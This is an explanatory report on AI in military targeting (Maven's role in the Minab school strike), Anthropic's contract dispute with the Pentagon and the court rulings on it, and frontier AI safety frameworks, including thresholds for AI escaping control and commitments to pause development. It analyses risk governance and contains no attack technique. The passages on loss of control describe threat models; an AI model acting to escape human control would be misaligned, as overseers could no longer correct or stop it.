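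The Maven Smart System then used the old record. Maven, a Palantir platform, combines satellite, drone and other intelligence to suggest targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, it also helped choose weapons in the Iran campaign. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the school, among other sites, for attack on the first day. They added that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that it had cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site.

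Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike. Pentagon officials say commanders make those decisions, and the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, but that matters less than it seems to, because a commander who approves a list of targets without rechecking the records behind it is relying on whoever last updated the database.

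Claude's role is less clear. Anthropic's model runs inside Maven, and the company and the Pentagon were already disputing contract terms when the missiles hit the school. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer states that Claude works with Maven and does not directly create targets. Neither report shows that Claude picked the school.

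The UN mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the base next door. Anzalone quotes its finding that the United States acted "wilfully", by which the mission means recklessly. The mission said the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence", but it did not find that anyone in the American military knew the building was full of children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that so was a second strike that day, on a sports complex in the city of Lamerd, where 22 people died. Central Command denies responsibility for Lamerd. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

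The planners meant to hit the building, so they never had to weigh the children's lives against a military gain. They had already broken their duty to do everything feasible to verify that the target was military. Even a limit of zero civilian deaths would not have saved the school, because the planners' records showed no civilians inside it.

There is good evidence that the missiles were American, that the school building was chosen as the aim point and that the record was outdated. The claims about Maven's recommendation, and about staff trusting it too much, come from unnamed people describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released. KEYT reported that investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and cited an official who blamed the delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold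 the findings until after the midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also use more public information and must review targets more thoroughly before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases, so outdated entries remain until a person fixes them.

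### Precision and volume

Companies that sell targeting systems say their products let armies kill more precisely. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, replies that they mainly let armies kill more people. Both could be right, because AI can lower the average number of civilian deaths per strike while increasing the number of strikes enough to raise the total.

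With a limit of 10 civilian deaths per strike, 50 strikes permit up to 500 deaths and 1,000 strikes permit up to 10,000. Most strikes kill far fewer than 10 civilians. If AI allows 20 times as many strikes, the average number of deaths per strike must fall to a twentieth of what it was to keep the total the same. For 1,000 strikes to kill 500 civilians in total, the average would have to be half a death per strike.

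Strikes have increased, although nobody has shown how much of the increase AI caused. The United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in Iran in four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State (Hehir, 2026, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*). Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). That figure may be a count of munitions, since Cooper told Congress in May that his forces had used 13,629 of them, and one strike can use several.

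The evidence that each strike has become safer is much weaker. At Minab, the missiles accurately hit a wrongly chosen target, an error that better guidance cannot prevent. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has surely improved since then, but recognizing a building in an image is easier than knowing who uses it.

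No one can calculate the average number of deaths per American strike in Iran either. The World Health Organization's toll of 3,375 covers the whole country, so dividing it by the number of American strikes would not give that average. Cooper said in May that Central Command had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, and that he knew of only one active investigation into civilian casualties.

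More targets also leave less time to check each one. Checking 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each takes 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. One person could check them all in under six hours at the 20 seconds per target that +972's sources described. If one record in 1,000 is badly wrong and nobody catches the mistake, an air force that hits 50 targets a day will strike a place like the Minab school about once every three weeks, and one that hits 1,000 a day will do so daily.

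A few such mistakes can account for most of the civilian deaths in a campaign. The American air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians by the Pentagon's count, most of them in two strikes. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, counted at least 224 deaths in the 52-day campaign, about as many as it had recorded from American attacks there in the previous 23 years. An average or a limit on each strike is a poor guide to the harm a campaign does when a few strikes cause most of the deaths.

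An error like the one at Minab can happen without AI. In 1999 American bombers destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the people who chose the target had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases did not show where the embassy was. AI might even have saved the school, because a program that compared the 2019 note and the satellite images with the database could have flagged the conflict before anyone approved the strike. Maven had no such checks until after the strike.

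The Pentagon's civilian-protection staff developed an AI assistant that cut the time needed to assess the civilians around a target by 97% in an Army exercise, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). A defense official told the outlet that a related tool, developed with Maven, gave civilians a "better layer of protection". Faster assessments could help a great deal if officers use the time saved to examine doubtful targets more closely, but much less if they use it to add targets.

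The proportionality rule applies to each attack, and as Hehir points out, 1,000 attacks that are each lawful can together kill thousands of civilians. A commander could answer that more strikes also bring more military gain, and that a quick war may kill fewer people than a slow one. This is possible, but the rule does not require anyone to show it. A daily cap like the one Israel briefly adopted would at least force someone to add up the deaths. Schmitt's worry about quotas is a good reason to word such a cap carefully, and perhaps to make each further strike harder to approve as the total rises.

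### The offices meant to reduce civilian harm

After heavy civilian losses in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan in 2022. The plan set out how to monitor, investigate and make amends for civilian harm, and came with training and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (Just Security, 2025). The department also had $3 million a year for condolence payments. Staff in the regional commands mapped where civilians were, and some acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes.

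The Pentagon's civilian-protection program cost about $80 million a year. Early in 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, asked the top commanders whether to cut 65% of its staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish it. Nine chose the 65% cut, and two others asked to keep everything, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command also wanted to keep its full team, and warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Only the Department of the Army, under a civilian appointee, agreed to abolish the program.

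Hegseth cut the program from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists (The Intercept puts the original team at 10), but it entered the Iran war with one. By June 2025 the Army had folded the Center into other offices, which one official called "strategic sidelining" in *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). The Center shrank from 40 people to nine. It still exists because federal law requires it, but two officials told The Intercept that its staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab.

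The Pentagon also stopped work on a database of civilian harm. In May 2026 its inspector general called the protection effort largely "inactive" and found that the department could not protect civilians adequately or track the harm it caused. When Airwars tried to report casualties from the January attack on Venezuela, it learned that the responsible command had no procedure for receiving such reports.

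A full team would have had a good chance of catching the mistake and saving the school, but it might still have missed it. Bloomberg linked the lack of a civilian-harm assessment at Minab to the staff cuts, and Central Command's memo had predicted this kind of error. But the wrong database entry was years old and had gone uncorrected even when the program was fully staffed. The specialists would also have had to pick out one site among the hundreds on the first day's list.

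The survivors and the families of the dead have had little recourse. The UN mission wrote to Washington three times about the strike and got no reply, according to Shalev. The mission has called for reparations but cannot order them. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) asks for the families to be told the truth about who was responsible.

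In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed rebuilding the program with 70 full-time staff, who would investigate harm, report to Congress and handle payments to victims. The commanders whom Hegseth had overruled the year before supported the plan. As of August, the Pentagon had not yet carried it out.

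## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses

While the Pentagon was cutting back its civilian-protection program, Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, was trying to keep contract terms that barred the armed forces from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed every lawful use. When Anthropic refused, the government blacklisted it, and two courts have since reached opposite results.

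### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows that their terms were looser than an ordinary customer's. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the two prohibitions always applied. The Pentagon did not treat the prohibitions as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

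That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this demand general policy in an AI strategy memo titled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). In a passage quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, the memo calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explained that under this wording, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

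Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, for different reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude could not yet operate them reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. A better model could resolve that objection, but it would also make mass surveillance easier.

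Both prohibitions were narrow. The surveillance clause protected only Americans, and the weapons clause would probably not have covered the strikes in Iran, because officers approved them, even if Claude had suggested targets. Anthropic also could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so it depended on the Pentagon to follow them.

### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

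Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said his other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger.

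Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic" and accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon nevertheless kept the right to use Claude for up to six months, and the war with Iran began on 28 February.

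The formal designation came on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports identified that operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the blacklisting, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

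On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the government began discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's next model. Officials would have been very unlikely to do either if they really feared sabotage.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had invoked two laws against supply-chain risks, one from 2010 and one from 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under the 2018 law, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one there and one in California.

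| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Blocks the designation under the 2010 law for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Strikes down the designation under the 2010 law and the ban on contractors |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 law, by two votes to one |

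The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that Anthropic did not fit that description. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic had shown that it could not reach or shut down a model once the military had it. The government's remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She rejected only one claim outright, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

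The 2018 law has a wider definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote kill switch, but it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the judges thought the military could not be expected to keep using an old version forever. Lin found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before they use it, which partly answers this concern.

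The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) excerpts the D.C. Circuit's opinion, in which Katsas points out that the Pentagon tolerated Anthropic's advocacy of AI limits throughout 2024 and 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when the talks failed. That is good evidence that Anthropic's refusal prompted its exclusion. But Lin's finding that the government wanted to make an example of the company better explains why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

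Both rulings can stand because they apply different definitions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain for now.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive sabotage, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies. The association has an interest in the outcome and had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

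On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the petition was still pending when he wrote.

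Neither court had to decide whether the military should use AI to kill without human approval or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, it compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court's comparison did not include the people the two prohibitions were meant to protect.

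### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was criticising a competitor on the day he lost the government's business, so his view should be given somewhat less weight. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that the Pentagon later made agreements with a group of companies for classified work, and said they had accepted "lawful operational use". The Pentagon also planned to put xAI's model Grok on its classified and unclassified networks, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

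Anthropic's terms forbid two named uses even if they are legal. A "lawful operational use" clause forbids only what the law already forbids, so by itself it adds no protection for third parties. If the law changes, or the Pentagon's lawyers change their reading of it, the supplier's limit changes too. A safety layer could in principle do more than either kind of clause, because software can block a request that a contract would only make a breach. Its effect would depend on what it blocks and who can switch it off.

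### What "lawful" leaves open

Surveillance shows the gap most clearly. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to piece together one person's movements, contacts and opinions from records the government lawfully holds. Doing this for 10 million people would take 5,000 analysts a full year. Few agencies could spare that many, so the cost of labour protected most people regardless of the law. An AI system might do the same work in days while following the same rules. A contract that permits every lawful use permits this one, unless a statute or court forbids it.

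The law gives more guidance on autonomous weapons, because the proportionality rule and the duty to take precautions still apply. But neither sets a maximum error rate for the software that identifies targets. If a weapon misidentifies one target in 100, about 50 of 5,000 attacks will hit the wrong target. Anthropic might consider that rate unacceptable while the Pentagon's lawyers consider it lawful, without either misreading the law.

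Pentagon policy can be stricter than the law, but a secretary can withdraw it. In his memo, Hegseth told officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his directives. The Pentagon is also the first to judge what the law allows, usually in secret. The D.C. Circuit held that judges owe it "more deference" where national security is involved.

### Company, president or Congress

A supplier has the right to refuse, first, because it is free not to sell. An engineer who thinks a certain use of a product will kill the wrong people may decline to provide it for that use, even if the use is legal and the customer is a government. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not deprive the Pentagon of anything it was entitled to. Anthropic also knew how Claude tends to fail, stated its terms openly, and offered to help the Pentagon replace its product.

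Very few companies make frontier models, so if all of them attached the same condition, it would in effect bind the state, though nobody elected the people who wrote it. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a prohibition. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would have required an officer in the middle of an attack to ask a company for permission. A fixed prohibition that both sides accept beforehand avoids this problem because the Pentagon can plan around it or buy elsewhere.

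Trump and Hegseth held that elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a president. A company's moral objections are also hard to predict, and the next supplier might object to defending an ally or to software that would spare civilians. Amodei conceded much of this when he said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon.

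But elections are a weak check on uses that voters never hear about, and the families in Minab could not vote in American elections. The argument also gives officials good reason to end a contract whose terms they reject, but no reason to stop other companies from trading with the supplier, which the government also needed to justify. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, criticises officials who make flimsy national security allegations against businesses.

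A statute would avoid some of these problems. Congress could publicly forbid specific uses, and the law would bind every supplier and every later defense secretary. No company would lose business to a less scrupulous rival by respecting the limit. Amodei's complaint that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology is also an argument for new legislation, because a company's terms protect people only from its own products.

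This dispute also gives the best reason to doubt that a statute would settle things. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues from Congress's own words that it designed the 2018 law for other threats. Two judges nevertheless applied it to a supplier that had openly refused a contract term. A ban on "mass surveillance" or "autonomous" weapons could likewise be read too broadly, or too narrowly, and secrecy would make violations hard to find. Congress also answers to Americans, so it has a much better claim to decide how far the government may watch them than to decide what risks a foreign family should face from an autonomous weapon. Someone has to make the second decision, though, and a legislature at least makes it in the open.

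### Whether refusing protects anyone

OpenAI's deal seems to support the replaceability argument that holding back achieves nothing if a rival steps in. People near a target are no safer if the rival's model is as good as Claude, and may be worse off if it is less reliable. The Pentagon had several other suppliers by the time it needed to finish removing Claude, so Anthropic's refusal probably did little to prevent the two uses directly.

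Anthropic's refusal could have had more effect if other suppliers had held to the same terms. There was some support for this inside OpenAI and Google, where some employees filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities. The designation made a joint refusal less likely. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and any company considering refusing the same uses now has to allow for a similar loss.

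## AI companies' own limits on catastrophic risk

Anthropic's two prohibitions limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude, and the company also has rules for itself. Like its main rivals, it publishes a safety framework that sets out when it will restrict, delay or stop a model because of severe risk. These frameworks deal with harms far larger than an air strike, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but the developers still write most of the contents.

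### From capability threshold to release

A framework begins with capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four, and one of them covers biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

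Anthropic's staff first test how much a model helps with dangerous tasks. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, which it thought could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. It instead asked staff to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold for extra safeguards. If they cannot, the company adds those safeguards. For biological weapons, they include programs that screen requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the screening, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic then assesses the remaining risk and decides whether the benefits justify it.

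The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

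Astra was the first model to reach that level, and OpenAI responded by setting out stronger safeguards for its release. Even a model that crosses the higher threshold can therefore be released, but under stricter conditions. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

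Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework requires staff to show in a detailed analysis that they have reduced the risk to a manageable level before launch. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" any of a list of disasters. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese developer, published a framework in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sets red lines that a model must not cross and yellow lines that give early warning.

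xAI's August 2025 framework has unusually exact numbers, but they are benchmark scores. One of them allows release if the model lies less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. Anyone can check a score like that, but it doesn't translate into a probability of catastrophe.

Companies also differ on which dangers their limits cover. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, where Astra reached OpenAI's highest level. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the main threats it assesses.

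### Who decides inside the company

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They normally send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, only after approving it.

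Anthropic requires a full outside review of a report if it covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request an outside review of all or part of any report, which may be public or private. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, so the company can decide before it hears from them.

At OpenAI, a group of senior safety staff makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

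People outside the companies have almost no recourse. Anthropic's employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. The policy has no such channel for members of the public who think Anthropic is taking too much risk. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

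### A threshold crossed in November 2026

Anthropic's fourth threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A company that crosses it could see every other danger on its list arrive sooner than planned. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as two ordinary years of progress in one year. If an ordinary year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a doubled year has to multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), not 18.

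In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had seen the confidential version of Anthropic's report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the example above, that factor gives a year of about 76, against a threshold of 81. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

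On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. Zinner found no separate public announcement. Relying on forecasts makes sense, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing its forecasts for future models.

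Under the policy, crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and stronger attempts to break its own safeguards. It does not by itself require the company to stop or to pause releases. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company did pause the general release of new advanced models at the end of November.

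### How the commitment to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was stricter. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's requirement that the company "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic foresaw loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe.

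| Version | Start date | Rule on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause training if safety procedures fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks fit |

The second version of Anthropic's policy kept the commitment in its main text but weakened it with a footnote. If a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then add little to the risk. Anthropic now describes the old policy as having applied "without regard to" what other developers did, which overlooks that footnote.

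Anthropic also relaxed several details. It lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because it thought testing more often made the tests worse. In May 2025 it decided that the security level it was preparing for its models need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing them. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the dangers this level addressed came mainly from the many people who might use one without safeguards. Both explanations are sensible, but Anthropic was lowering a standard that it had to meet itself.

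Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the automated-research threshold. The old commitment was becoming more likely to require a pause, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid one.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

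Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, commits the company to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions match theirs.

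Neither commitment covers a close race against a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which is the situation the race argument is about and the one in which an outsider would most want a firm limit. The policy does cover two other situations, but Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in either one.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a British research institute, notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, although the institute's first reaction to the rewritten policy was "rather negative". One argument for the change is that a company may well break a promise to stop even if its rivals don't when stopping would ruin it, and admitting this in advance is more honest than waiting. But a firm promise also lets rivals know that they can slow down without losing ground to at least one competitor. A conditional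 promise can give them that assurance only if they can see when its conditions apply.

### What companies may do when a rival is less careful

Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its limits depend partly on its competitors. It wrote in April 2025 that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

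These conditions are clear, but they would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose its safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could drop to 81% and still be more protective than the rival, but it would let through 19 dangerous requests in 100 instead of one. It would have to argue that this hardly mattered because attackers could use the rival's model anyway.

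Anthropic's current policy instead moves the most demanding measures, such as security able to withstand the best-resourced attackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. If a marginal risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. When Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high and still relies on such an argument, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of its rivals and describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

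Google DeepMind has made its adoption of some protocols depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, which is a looser condition than OpenAI's clause. Meta doesn't need a separate clause, because its threshold covers only attacks that its model would "uniquely" enable. Once a rival's model makes an attack possible, Meta's model no longer meets that condition, so the threshold becomes harder to cross even though nobody at Meta has decided to relax it.

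### How marginal risk drifts

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The weakness of this argument is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. If existing AI models carried a 2% risk of a catastrophe over the next ten years, and five developers in turn each released a model that added one percentage point, the total risk would rise to 7%.

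| Release | Risk before | Risk added | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 1 point | 3% |
| Second | 3% | 1 point | 4% |
| Third | 4% | 1 point | 5% |
| Fourth | 5% | 1 point | 6% |
| Fifth | 6% | 1 point | 7% |

Each developer can truthfully report that it added only one percentage point of risk, but together they have added five and more than tripled the total. A rule allowing one point per release would permit all five releases and a sixth, while a 5% cap on total risk would allow the first three and stop the fourth. A single company can raise the total in the same way if it compares each new model only with its previous one.

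Counting future releases makes this worse. Suppose two developers are about to release equally dangerous models, and each regards the other's release as unavoidable. Both can then report a marginal risk of zero, even though the two releases together raise the total risk. Similarly, in Parfit's case of the two gunmen, each can say that the other's bullet would have killed the victim anyway.

Marginal reasoning is sound when a second model only repeats help that anyone can already get. If people can freely download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, a second model that gives the same explanation adds little danger. Marginal reasoning is much less convincing for loss of control, because every separately trained system is another chance for something to go wrong.

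One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. For the most advanced biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's threshold compares what a team could do using the model with what it could have done if the best AI models available were those of 2023, so rivals' later releases can't raise the baseline. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the existing risk, and thezvi praises its August report for giving both the absolute and the marginal risk. Publishing the absolute risk at least lets readers see it rise, although the policy doesn't set a level at which it becomes too high.

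### The case for limiting the risk itself

A risk threshold is a cap on total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that developers should define such thresholds but not yet rely on them alone. Other industries already use them. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. The paper found no comparable limits at AI companies in 2024, although a company that releases a model always accepts some risk, whether or not it states how much.

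They think risk thresholds would help companies spend safety money where it reduces the most risk and would keep them from settling too early on particular safeguards. Perhaps the best reason to set a limit in advance is that it makes motivated reasoning harder. A company that has already spent heavily on training a model will be tempted to decide that its risk is acceptable. A capability threshold doesn't prevent this by itself, because it identifies a dangerous ability without specifying how much risk is too much.

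Koessler and colleagues suggest setting an acceptable level of risk first and deriving capability thresholds from it. Suppose, for example, that ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, for a yearly risk of about 0.1%. If a regulator allows a new model to add at most 0.1 percentage points, the model may at most double each group's chance. The developer then sets its capability threshold at the test result that corresponds to doubling. If safeguards keep nine of the ten groups from using the model, it could make the remaining group 11 times as likely to succeed before reaching the same limit.

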